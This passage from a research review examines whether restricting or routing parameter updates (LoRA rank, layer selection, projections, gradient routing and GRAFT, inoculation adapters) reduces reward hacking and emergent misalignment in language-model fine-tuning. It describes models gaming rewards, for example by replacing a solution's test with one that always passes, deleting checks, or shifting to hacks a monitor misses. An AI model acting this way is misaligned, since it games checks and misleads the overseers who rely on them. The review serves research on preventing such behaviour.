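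Yang and colleagues' ablations of RoPO come closer to a causal test. One version lacks the reflections and another lacks the small rotations, but both still preserve every angle. If preserving the angles were what mattered, both versions should clearly beat DoRA, which does not preserve them.

| Version | Mistral 7B win rate | Mistral 7B length | Llama 3 8B win rate | Llama 3 8B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
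| RoPO | 11.4% | 1,042 | 13.7% | 1,083 |
| RoPO without reflections | 9.5% | 939 | 10.6% | 917 |
| RoPO without small rotations | 10.2% | 1,070 | 11.4% | 1,092 |
| DPO with DoRA | 10.0% | 967 | 11.2% | 998 |

On both models, DoRA's length-controlled win rate falls between those of the two reduced versions. Yang and colleagues conclude that every part of RoPO is necessary, which fits the drop in win rate. But the same results suggest that preserving angles is neither enough to reach RoPO's win rate nor necessary for short answers. The full method may do better because it can update the weights in more useful directions.

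LD-DPO gives further reason for doubt, because it changes only the loss and leaves all weights trainable, yet it produced shorter answers than RoPO with about the same win rate. Restricting which parameters are trained is therefore one of several ways to shorten answers, and changing the loss is simpler.

The methods also used different learning rates: 0.000001 for full DPO, 0.00002 for LoRA and DoRA, and 0.001 for RoPO. These rates are not directly comparable, because changing a rotation angle by a given amount is not equivalent to changing a weight by that amount. But the learning rate affects how much each model changes in one pass over the data, so LoRA might have produced different results at another rate.

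### Comparing methods at equal KL divergence

A restricted model that stays closer to the starting model can look better or worse than a fully trained one for reasons unrelated to the restriction. In the formula that Rafailov and colleagues fitted to their Pythia runs, quality depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. As an invented example, suppose that quality under this formula peaks at d = 2, with a win rate 20 points above the starting model's, and that restricted and full training follow the same curve.

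Full and restricted training are equivalent in this example, but comparing them at different values of d can make either one look better. If full training ends at d = 4 and restricted training at d = 2, full training gains 12 points and restricted training gains 20. The restriction appears to have prevented reward hacking, but a higher β would have done the same. If full training instead ends at d = 2 and restricted training at d = 0.5, full training gains 20 points and restricted training gains 12, so the restriction appears to do harm.

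A fair test would train both restricted and unrestricted models at several values of β and several learning rates, save checkpoints throughout, and plot quality against KL divergence from the reference model for each. Matching β or the number of updates is not enough, because the two models can still move different distances from the reference model. Restricted training would count as reducing reward hacking if its quality were higher at the same KL divergence, or fell more slowly after the peak.

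*Direct Preference Optimization* already applied this standard when it introduced DPO. It compares methods by plotting true reward against KL divergence, measured every 100 training steps across 22 runs, because a slightly higher reward may not justify a much larger KL divergence. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) similarly relates reward, win rate and answer length to the square root of the KL divergence in PPO runs with LoRA. Beyond a certain point, the win rate dropped sharply while answers stayed about the same length, so neither the length nor the final score alone would have shown where the decline began.

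Length complicates the test, because the KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens. A model whose KL divergence from its reference averages 0.05 per token has a total of 10 over 200 tokens and 20 over 400. Two models could therefore differ in total KL divergence only because one writes longer responses. Researchers should also report the divergence per token, and compare length and other known artefacts at each point on the curve.

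Yang and colleagues come close to this test but do not plot quality against KL divergence. During training on Llama 3 8B, RoPO lowered the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses about as much as DPO with β = 0.3 did. On Mistral 7B, RoPO had a higher win rate than DPO with β = 0.3 and produced shorter answers. These results weakly suggest that RoPO does better for the same amount of change. But they come from different models, and the probabilities of responses in a dataset don't measure how far the model's own answers have moved.

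### DPO on selected layers

Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, asked which layers should receive a fixed number of trainable weights. They placed LoRA adapters in the attention matrices of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and trained for one epoch on 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. One version had rank-16 adapters in only the middle third of the layers. Another had exactly the same number of parameters spread over all the layers, at rank 5 or 6. A larger version had rank-16 adapters in every layer, with about three times as many parameters.

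At equal size, adapters in the middle third of the layers reached a lower DPO loss on held-out pairs than adapters spread over all layers, by 0.0086 for Qwen and 0.0057 for Llama. Both differences held across three random seeds. Judge models did not consistently prefer the answers from the version with the lower loss. On Llama, two judges preferred the version with adapters spread over all layers. On Qwen, one judge preferred a concentrated version and two found no clear difference. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, a judge favoured the middle layers.

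The Llama result resembles reward hacking because the model with the lower loss gave worse answers. It is only weak evidence of reward hacking, since the judges compared models from a single seed and the gap in preference was under eight percentage points. Still, the result suggests that developers should not choose layers by held-out loss, which is how Chen and colleagues searched for the best block.

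They also trained adapters in every layer and then switched some of them off. With only the adapters in the middle third of the layers active, Qwen kept 76% of the improvement in loss and Llama kept 65%. Switching off those adapters had no clear effect on the judged quality of the answers in either model, but switching off the adapters in the first third lowered Llama's quality by 0.46 on a five-point scale.

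If the layers that reduce the loss are not the ones that improve the answers, freezing some layers could separate the two effects. But the evidence that these layers differ is fragile. Switching off layers 9 to 19 in Llama, a slightly earlier block than the middle third, did lower quality, by 0.26. Adapters trained together may also depend on one another, so removing a block after training may not have the same effect as never training it.

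Chen and colleagues did not aim to study reward hacking, and their main comparisons do not report answer length or track quality during training. Their models may not have trained far enough to over-optimise. For Qwen, training the best block of layers lowered the held-out loss only from 0.693 to 0.675, and training the first nine layers barely changed it.

### Masks and LoRA rank

Two methods have names that suggest restricted training, but neither restricts which parameters are trained. *SparsePO* (2024) masks tokens rather than weights, and the learned masks set how much each token of a response counts in the loss. *Intermediate direct preference optimization* (Kojima, 2024) calculates an additional DPO loss at selected layers without freezing any parameters. With the additional loss at layer 22 of 32, the model beat ordinary DPO in 52.5% of comparisons. In Yang and colleagues' experiments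 on Mistral 7B, Kojima's method led to longer answers than DPO and a lower win rate.

Mukherjee and colleagues ran the only trial of a true weight mask in DPO, training just the weights that an earlier run had changed. They tested whether the mask reproduced ordinary DPO, not whether a different mask would prevent an exploit. Chen and colleagues state that they did not make comparisons with learned masks or random sets of layers.

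Varying the rank of LoRA would be an easy way to test the capacity hypothesis, since rank sets the number of trainable parameters. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to such a test. Its 480 training runs cover every combination of four models, two ranks, two judges, two values of β, five training sequences and three seeds. Results at rank 16 and rank 64 were roughly the same. The researchers lacked the memory to run full training for comparison, and their safety and helpfulness scores do not show whether the models had passed a peak in quality.

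Rank-16 adapters may already have too much capacity for the restriction to matter. Barla and colleagues' DPO baseline, which appears to have used them, still over-optimised after several epochs. *LoRTA* (Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues, 2024) restricts training much more tightly by sharing parameters across layers and attention matrices. For Llama 2 7B, it trains about 17,000 parameters at rank 4, compared with 2.1 million for LoRA. The paper reports comparable performance on several tasks, including preference optimisation. If small capacity pushes a model towards simple artefacts, researchers should check adapters of this size for longer answers, but comparable performance alone does not show whether answers became longer.

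None of these trials, which restrict DPO training by layer, mask or rank, directly measures reward hacking. They show that restricted DPO can lower the loss and often improve answers. A remedy for reward hacking would need to do this, but ordinary DPO does it too.

### Merging successive models

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) acts on the weights without restricting their training. It starts from iterative DPO, which uses the model from each round as the reference model for the next. Changes in the next round are therefore measured against a model that contains any errors learned in the previous one.

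TPMM-DPO instead builds each new reference model by averaging the weights of the models from all rounds so far, including the starting model. It learns each model's share of the average by minimising a preference loss, with an added term that discourages giving one model the entire share. Every weight of the language model remains trainable in each round.

Fu and Xue tested this on Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds, using the helpful half of Anthropic's dataset. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs to imitate raters' mistakes. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge.

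| Round | Iterative DPO, no swaps | TPMM-DPO, no swaps | Iterative DPO, 10% swapped | TPMM-DPO, 10% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.1% | 61.5% | 62.9% |
| 3 | 63.9% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 68.4% |

With 10% of the labels wrong, iterative DPO got worse in the third round, while TPMM-DPO kept improving. The 1.8-point decline is small for a test on 1,000 prompts, but its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1 nano also fell, from 28.7% to 23.4%. Without the added errors, iterative DPO did not decline within three rounds, so at least in this experiment the decline depended on faulty labels. When half the labels were wrong, neither method did better than the starting model by the third round.

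Averaging probably keeps the reference model closer to the starting point, which would make the method similar to a stronger KL constraint. Fu and Xue report no KL divergences, so their results do not show whether the merged reference gives better answers for the same amount of change from the starting point.

One of their settings bears directly on restricted training, because the step that learned the averaging weights adjusted at most three numbers, one for each earlier model. When they learned these weights from the preference loss alone, nearly all the weight went to a single model. This produced a worse reference than a more even average would have, and the final win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

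## Restricted updates in reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Few trials of restricted DPO have measured reward hacking. Researchers have studied restricted updates more closely in reinforcement learning, where they can compare the reward with a separate measure of quality, and in supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning results may not carry over to DPO, because reinforcement learning uses a reward model or a program to score the responses the model writes during training, while standard DPO never scores new responses.

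### LoRA and the KL penalty in PPO

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so it might keep a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* tested this in PPO runs on LLaMA 7B. The rank-8 adapters in the attention matrices had about 0.2% as many parameters as the model. For 805 instructions, several judge models compared the trained models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

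| Training | Penalty for moving away from the reference model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 37.0% |
| Full PPO | KL | 46.7% |
| PPO with LoRA | KL | 47.5% |
| PPO with LoRA | Jensen-Shannon | 49.8% |
| PPO with LoRA | None | 48.2% |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the trained model and the reference model with the average of their two distributions.

PPO with LoRA did about as well as full PPO, but the models differed in more than which weights were trained. The full PPO model was a public checkpoint that other researchers had trained for the equivalent of 40 steps and selected by win rate, while the LoRA models were trained for 100 steps.

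Removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate, and the researchers conjecture that LoRA itself acts as a regulariser. They lacked the hardware to run full PPO without the penalty, so the experiment can't confirm this. Removing the penalty also made little difference in Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, so it may do little harm in many PPO runs.

LoRA also did not keep KL divergence as low as the penalty did. By step 180, divergence was about six times as large without any penalty as with the standard one, although win rates were still between 47% and 49%. Win rates were highest at a divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 per token and dropped sharply beyond that. Rewarding divergence instead of penalising it moved the model so far that even the reward levelled off or fell. A model trained with rank-8 adapters can therefore still over-optimise.

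There is better evidence that LoRA helped with factual accuracy. The models wrote biographies of 183 people, and an automatic scorer checked each claim. After supervised fine-tuning, 39.7% of the claims were correct. Full PPO lowered this to 34.5%, while PPO with LoRA and the KL penalty left it at 39.4%. The fully trained model also wrote longer biographies, averaging 248 tokens compared with 171, which may require more obscure facts. But length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the LoRA model trained without a penalty averaged 218 tokens and still got 38.4% of its claims right.

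A higher win rate with less accurate answers resembles reward hacking, and LoRA seems to have reduced the loss of accuracy. This is a reason to test factual accuracy in restricted DPO. It is weak evidence that DPO would benefit in the same way, because DPO does not score new responses and LoRA does not make up for that.

### LoRA rank and KL divergence

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the rank of an adapter limits how far a model diverges from the reference model. They trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on reasoning tasks, using short GRPO runs. LoRA preserved accuracy without a KL penalty, and models with higher-rank adapters diverged further.

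They also derived an upper bound on the KL divergence for a network with a single layer. Leaving out a small error term, it has the form

KL ≤ M · e^M, where M = C(2√r + √d + √k)²

Here r is the rank, d and k are the layer's output and input sizes, and C depends on the learning rate, the gradients and the number of steps. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, raising the rank from 1 to 64 increases the squared term by 23%, from 16,900 to 20,736. C grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps, so a longer run can easily cancel the effect of a lower rank in this bound.

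The theorem also assumes that both LoRA matrices start with random values, whereas standard LoRA starts B at zero. Rottman and colleagues present the bound as intuition for why rank matters, not as a prediction for real language models.

The link between rank and divergence could plausibly hold in DPO too, since it concerns how far an adapter can change a model's outputs. But lowering the rank might then have no more benefit than raising β, and these experiments did not compare quality at equal KL divergence.

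### Projecting updates onto clean directions

A restriction can also limit the directions of an update rather than its rank. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained the model on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let it earn the reward without solving the problem. They measured true performance on problems without the loophole.

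They first compared a hacking run with a clean one. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the starting weights from the trained weights and found the direction in which this difference changed the layer's output most. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction at step 20 and at step 80. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 less in the hacking run. In the least similar layers of the hacking run, it was sometimes below 0.1.

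The main direction therefore changed more when the model learned to hack, but this doesn't show that the change caused the hacking. With ordinary training, the model was already earning nearly the maximum reward from the loophole by about step 50, so the comparison includes the period when it switched strategy. Learning any new strategy might change the direction of the updates.

To prevent the drift, Deng and colleagues first ran a small number of supervised training steps on clean data. They took the K strongest output directions of the resulting weight change as the columns of a matrix U, and replaced every later gradient G with

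G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The diagonal matrix Λ weights each of the K chosen directions by its singular value divided by the sum of all K. For example, if K is 2 and the singular values are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If a gradient has components of 2 and 2 along these directions and 10 along a third, they become 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The largest component becomes 0 because its direction is not one of the K. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately, can still move the final update partly outside the chosen directions.

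The table shows the true reward, which is at most 1.

| Training | Best during the run | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

With one direction, the model did not reach the hacking stage within 400 steps. With five or ten, it did not reach it until about step 200. If the stated batch size counts responses rather than prompts, an epoch is about 95 steps, so the last column shows the models at about step 190, just before hacking began with five or ten directions.

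Deng and colleagues did not compare their method with a projection onto the same number of random directions, which would show whether the clean directions matter. Allowing each layer's output to change in only a few directions could delay hacking simply by slowing all learning. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of loophole.

The method also needs directions from a training run without the exploit, so developers must know enough about the exploit to build data that excludes it. To stop DPO from exploiting length, they could train on pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are equally long, then project the main run's gradients onto the resulting directions. Altaf's measurements suggest that this might not work, because learning the preferences had barely affected the strongest directions of a DPO update. Those directions may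 also fail to separate good preferences from an artefact.

DPO also differs in when the model learns the exploit. In this experiment, the model first improved at mathematics and then switched to the loophole. A DPO model can learn to write both better and longer answers from the same pairs, starting at the first training step.

### Gradient regularisation

*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) leaves all the weights trainable. It guides training towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights barely affect the objective. The paper derives a theoretical link between flatness and the accuracy of the reward model, and finds that gradient size correlates with reward accuracy in RLHF.

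A common form of gradient regularisation adds a multiple of ½‖g‖² to the loss L, where g is the loss's gradient. The gradient of this extra term depends on second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large network. A finite-difference estimate needs only two ordinary gradients:

gradient of ½‖g‖² ≈ [ ∇L(θ + εg) − ∇L(θ) ] / ε

where θ is the weights and ε is a small number. The added term penalises steep regions but does not exclude any direction in advance, so it needs no clean run.

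In the paper's experiments, gradient regularisation worked better than a KL penalty. It raised GPT-judged win rates in RLHF, kept models from focusing too much on format in mathematics with rule-based rewards, and stopped them from exploiting a judge model. It did less well in Deng and colleagues' test. The true reward was 0.39 after one epoch, compared with 0.19 for ordinary training, but had also fallen to zero after two.

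The results may differ because the exploits differ. If a learned reward model makes more mistakes in steep regions, avoiding those regions should help. A loophole in the prompt may work equally well in a flat region, so favouring flat regions may not stop the model from exploiting it. Deng and colleagues were also comparing a rival method with their own, and their own may have had better settings.

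It is unclear whether this method would help in DPO. The gradient on a DPO pair shrinks as the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards grows, so the gradient can be small even if the implicit reward has not become more accurate. Penalising large gradients might even favour large margins. Before using the method in DPO, researchers would need to check that gradient size still correlates with answer quality.

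### How little capacity reinforcement learning needs

Experiments that rewarded correct answers suggest that even rank-1 LoRA adapters can store a lot, so their small size may not prevent a model from learning an exploit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training when Llama 3.1 8B learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. It tried several learning rates for each rank, so a poorly chosen rate did not hold LoRA back.

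Their explanation is that reinforcement learning gives a model little information to store. If a program marks each attempt right or wrong, an attempt provides at most about one bit, however long it is. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number.

A preference label also carries at most one bit, so the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback carry at most about 61,000 bits of preferences. This undercounts the information in DPO when other models wrote the responses, because the model can also learn from the text itself. The estimate is more accurate when the model being trained wrote both responses. A rule such as "write more" takes very little information, so even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter can probably store it.

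Thinking Machines' experiments measured learning with a correct reward. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) did the same and found a limit to the result. It trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 5,399 difficult mathematics problems. The rank-1 model scored 79.3% and the fully trained one 77.3%. Scores from full training varied by more than seven points between seeds, so this difference is little evidence that either method is better.

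However, training failed at high ranks. Accuracy fell from 73.1% at rank 64 to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256, and larger batches did not prevent this. The study used the same learning rate and scaling rule for every rank, and the failure may depend on those settings, since Thinking Machines did not see it.

Higher-rank adapters also used only a small part of their available rank. Kazakov and Javat measured effective rank, the number of directions that contribute substantially to an update. It averaged 4.7 at rank 8, 13.8 at rank 64 and 18.0 at rank 256. An adapter's nominal rank is therefore a poor guide to how tightly it restricts training. An experiment that varies rank in DPO should tune the learning rate separately for each rank, because otherwise unstable training could be mistaken for an effect of capacity.

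The choice of which matrices to train can matter as much as the number of parameters trained. In Thinking Machines' experiments, adapters in the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters in the neuron blocks, even with about the same number of parameters (250 million and 240 million). A smaller gain in quality in trials of restricted DPO that trained only attention matrices, including RoPO, could therefore come from the choice of matrices rather than the limit on capacity.

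### LoRA rank and misbehaviour that spreads

An adapter too small to learn a task directly may rely on an undesirable behaviour the model can already produce. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found signs of this in supervised fine-tuning. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples also starts to misbehave on unrelated tasks.

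They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for one epoch on 6,000 code samples with security flaws, using LoRA at four ranks. Each model then gave 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code. A judge model rated the answers, and only coherent ones could count as misbehaviour.

| LoRA rank | Misbehaviour on unrelated questions | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% | 79% |
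| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 93% |

Misbehaviour on unrelated questions became less common as rank rose, while insecure code became more common, though not steadily. Each rank had only one training run, so differences between neighbouring ranks are uncertain. But the gap between ranks 1 and 64 is too large to be sampling error in the answers.

Full training also stayed near zero on the unrelated questions, at 0.3% compared with 3.4% for rank-32 LoRA in a separate comparison with several seeds. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular value structures, so full training is not just LoRA at a very high rank.

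Within the Qwen2.5 family, Drake and Eberstadt found that training more weights reduced the spread of misbehaviour only in the 32B model trained on insecure code. In the 7B and 14B models, misbehaviour stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. When they fully trained the 32B model on bad medical advice instead, about 22% of its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned.

Misbehaviour that spreads in this way is a side effect of learning from the examples, not reward hacking. In reward hacking, the exploit itself improves the training score, as longer answers can in DPO. This training used no reward or preferences, and the model's answers to the unrelated questions could not affect its loss.

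However, the proposed cause resembles the capacity hypothesis. Drake and Eberstadt identified a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with broad misbehaviour. They suggest that a small adapter moves the model along this direction because doing so is an easy way to make insecure code more likely, whereas a larger adapter can learn the code separately. Before training, a push in this direction lowered the loss on insecure code, while a random push had almost no effect. But the first push also lowered the loss on secure code by about 70% as much, so most of its benefit was not specific to the harmful examples.

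Drake and Eberstadt also tested the size of an update separately from its rank. They trained all the weights but penalised the weights' squared distance from their starting values. Even the strongest penalty left misbehaviour on unrelated questions at 1.1%, although it stopped the model from learning to write insecure code. Keeping an update small therefore did not have the same effect as keeping its rank low.

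Drake and Eberstadt also tried to block the harmful direction. They removed it from the model's activations during rank-32 training on insecure code, then restored it for testing. The model misbehaved in 2.0% of its coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was removed instead. Because of this random control, the result is stronger evidence than Deng and colleagues' test that the choice of direction matters, but it comes from a single run.

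A related intervention had the opposite effect on bad medical advice. When Drake and Eberstadt fully trained a 7B model while pushing its activations away from the harmful direction, misbehaviour rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three seeds. Random pushes lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt think the model learned to compensate for the push and kept compensating after the push stopped.

If researchers blocked a direction linked to length during DPO, the model might compensate in the same way. They would need to measure answer length after removing the block, because the model could give short answers during training and still have learned the exploit.

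## Trials of isolating an exploit in a removable module

Developers can let a model learn an exploit during training, but mainly in a module that they delete before release. They need some way to recognise at least part of the exploit, but they don't need to search for the weights that DPO changes or have trusted directions from a clean run.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example updates every trainable weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed choosing which weights each example may update. For example i, the weights outside the module change by −η · α_i · g_i, where η is the learning rate, α_i is the mask and g_i is the gradient. Setting α_i to 0 stops the example from updating these weights, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary training. The mask changes only the gradient, so the whole network still contributes to the output.

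In one experiment, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned about forests:

1. They labelled every story that contained words such as "tree" or "forest".
2. They added new neurons to some layers. On selected tokens in the labelled stories, they reduced the learning rate for the original parts of those layers, so that the new neurons did most of the learning.
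3. After training, they deleted the new neurons.
4. They fine-tuned the model briefly on 64 other stories to repair the damage from the deletion.

The new model predicted forest stories much worse than an ordinary model did, with a loss of 1.91 compared with 1.47. Its loss on other stories was also slightly higher, at 1.67 compared with 1.59. When trained further on forest stories, it relearned to predict them only slightly faster than a model that had never seen such stories. This suggests that the deletion removed most of the knowledge instead of hiding it.

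Developers with perfect labels could leave the labelled stories out of training. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing has an advantage when labels are incomplete, because of an effect they call absorption. Once the module contains features useful for forest stories, the model also uses them on unlabelled forest stories, and the gradients from those stories strengthen the same features. The benefit was small in this experiment. With 60% of the forest stories labelled, the loss after retraining was 1.53 with routing and 1.49 when the labelled stories were left out.

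A second experiment came closer to reward hacking. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond, which it was meant to reach, and a ghost, which it was meant to avoid. The training algorithm could observe which one the agent reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell when. When Cloud and colleagues penalised the agent for observed visits to the ghost, it learned to go there whenever the ghost was closer and unobserved. They also used routing to train a separate module for each goal, and deleted the ghost module. The agent then reached the diamond in 70% of the hardest tests, although the outcome had been observed in only 4% of training episodes.

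### How GRAFT works

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied this idea to reward hacking in language models. Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), adds two adapters of equal size to a frozen model. One stays in the final model and the other is removable. Both are active while the model attempts its tasks, and a monitor flags the attempts that it recognises as hacking. The adapters then receive different gradients:

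kept adapter: unflagged attempts + anchor attempts

removable adapter: unflagged attempts + 2 × flagged attempts

The monitor never changes the reward. A flagged attempt updates only one of the two adapters, so it would affect the whole model about half as much as an unflagged one. The model might then learn to favour hacks the monitor misses, so Ward and colleagues double the gradient from flagged attempts.

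Anchor attempts are used to train the kept adapter with the removable one switched off, so that the kept adapter learns to work alone. These attempts usually come from a separate environment where hacking is impossible.

The adapters consist of extra neurons because LoRA isolated the behaviour less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix each add an update to it. If they could make any update, an unflagged example would change both adapters identically, and they would tend to learn the same things. Separate neurons have their own inputs and outputs, so the two adapters can specialise more easily.

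### An arithmetic task with a faulty test

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers into an expression with a given value, using each number once. It returned both a solution and the program that tested it, and received the full reward if the solution passed. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the check that each number appeared once, or changing the problem to an easier one. A programmed monitor caught every case of the first hack and none of the others.

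Ward and colleagues measured hacking on the original task and accuracy on a version where hacking was impossible. They used LeetCode programming problems as anchors.

| Model | Hacking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% | 60.2% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| GRAFT without anchors, after deletion | 0.4% | 77.8% |

The main text reports an accuracy gain of about 16 percentage points, but the appendix figures used in this table give a gain of 19. Before deletion, the GRAFT model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of attempts.

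Penalising flagged attempts stopped the model from using the always-passing test, but the model learned to remove the check on the numbers and did so in about 26% of attempts. A developer who saw only the monitor's results could have concluded that the model never hacked. In a control experiment, Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one. The resulting model was as accurate as the GRAFT model but hacked in about 22% of attempts, so deletion alone does not explain GRAFT's low hacking rate.

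This experiment did not test whether the removable adapter can absorb hacks that the monitor misses, because no such hacks emerged during GRAFT training. Unlike training with the penalty, GRAFT let the model keep earning rewards from the always-passing test, so there was little pressure to find another method. Ward and colleagues call this effect "preempting exploration".

However, the removable adapter learned something broader than a single exploit. On LeetCode problems with an editable test, the model with both adapters hacked in 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly wrote the expected answers directly into its code, which had not been possible in the arithmetic task. Deleting the removable adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%. But in four of five further versions with different prompts, the adapter barely increased hacking, and deleting it lowered performance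 by 3 to 7 points, so it had also learned some useful ability.

GRAFT's advantage over other methods also depended on the task. When hacking was possible on only half the prompts, all the methods reached about the same accuracy, and inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on hacking as well. Inoculation prompting tells the model to cheat during training and omits that instruction afterwards.

The comparison with penalties assumes that the monitor misses some kinds of reward hacking. *Steering RL Training* reports that penalties prevented reward hacking when the monitor was always right, and that the resulting models did at least as well as one trained without a loophole. Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties failed, and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice.

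### Smaller tests and failures

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six simple environments. In one, the model answered questions about objects and earned extra reward on colour questions for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flagged every word except "indeed", and a penalty taught the model to use "indeed" consistently. With GRAFT, the model used both "indeed" and the flagged words during training, and deleting the adapter removed most of this behaviour, including the use of "indeed". This is better evidence of absorption than the arithmetic task, because undetected hacks did occur during training.

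When the monitor missed 90% of the hacks it could in principle detect, GRAFT still hacked less than a model trained with penalties, but it often performed worse on the task. Without anchors, its performance fell almost to zero in two of the six environments and below the starting model's in one other.

When Ward and colleagues reversed which words the monitor flagged in an addition task, the model still hacked in about 60% of cases after they deleted the adapter. The same reversal did little harm in two other environments, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks. GRAFT can therefore fail when the adapter learns too little from the flagged examples about the unflagged ones.

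A different failure occurred in a sorting task, where the model could earn reward by copying the list unsorted. In one version, the model copied every list, so the kept adapter had no correct attempts to learn from. A penalty worked slightly better because it made copying less rewarding, whereas GRAFT leaves the reward unchanged.

### Supervised training on fixed examples

Another experiment by Ward and colleagues is closer to standard DPO because the model learned from a fixed dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of AI models doing programming tasks. A judge model classified half of the records as containing reward hacking. They labelled a random 20% of the hacking records and trained only the removable adapter on them. They trained both adapters on nearly all the other records, about 44% of which also contained hacking.

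They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without an instruction to cheat. With the instruction, the GRAFT model never hacked after its removable module was deleted. The starting model and a model trained only on records without hacking each hacked on about 30% of tasks, and a model trained without routing hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on records without hacking.

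Ignoring an instruction is not always desirable. The result is also less impressive when the model isn't asked to cheat, because most methods, including the control without routing, then hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the control solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run. The labels covered a random sample of the hacks, whereas a real monitor tends to miss particular kinds.

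Preempting exploration can't explain this result, since the examples were fixed. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. One is absorption, and the other is that the removable adapter makes hacking records more likely, which lowers their loss, so the kept adapter learns less from them. Either could occur in DPO, but the experiments do not establish how much each contributed.

### Inoculation adapters

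Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train the two adapters separately in *Inoculation Adapters*, whereas GRAFT trains both at once. They first train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, leave it active and train a second adapter on data that contain both wanted and unwanted traits. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, the second has less need to learn it. After training, they delete the first adapter and keep the second.

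They tested this in nine supervised fine-tuning experiments. In one, a Qwen2.5-7B model was trained on French answers that recommended dangerous sports. The aim was for it to learn to answer in French without learning to misbehave on unrelated questions. The first adapter was trained on a different set of conversations, rewritten to contain misaligned advice. The method reduced misbehaviour more than inoculation prompting did, and it preserved the habit of answering in French about as well.

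Across all nine experiments, the basic method suppressed unwanted traits strongly but also weakened the wanted ones. Variants that learn when to turn the first adapter down kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The confidence intervals were wide, so it is unclear how much better these methods are than the alternatives.

A control experiment shows that the content of the first adapter matters. When Riché and colleagues replaced it with random weights of the same overall size, the results were similar to ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in some cases, but less than the original.

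None of the nine experiments tested reward hacking, although one of the unwanted traits was sycophancy, which preference data can reward. In Ward and colleagues' test on fixed programming records, GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter, but this test also had only one run per method.

### Adapters initialised with a steering vector

Both methods need examples that someone has identified as unwanted. A 2026 blog post that Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work describes a method intended to avoid labelling the model's attempts during training. The method uses about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions to programming problems, some written and some generated. Averaging the difference in the model's internal activations between the two solutions in each pair gives a steering vector, a direction associated with cheating.

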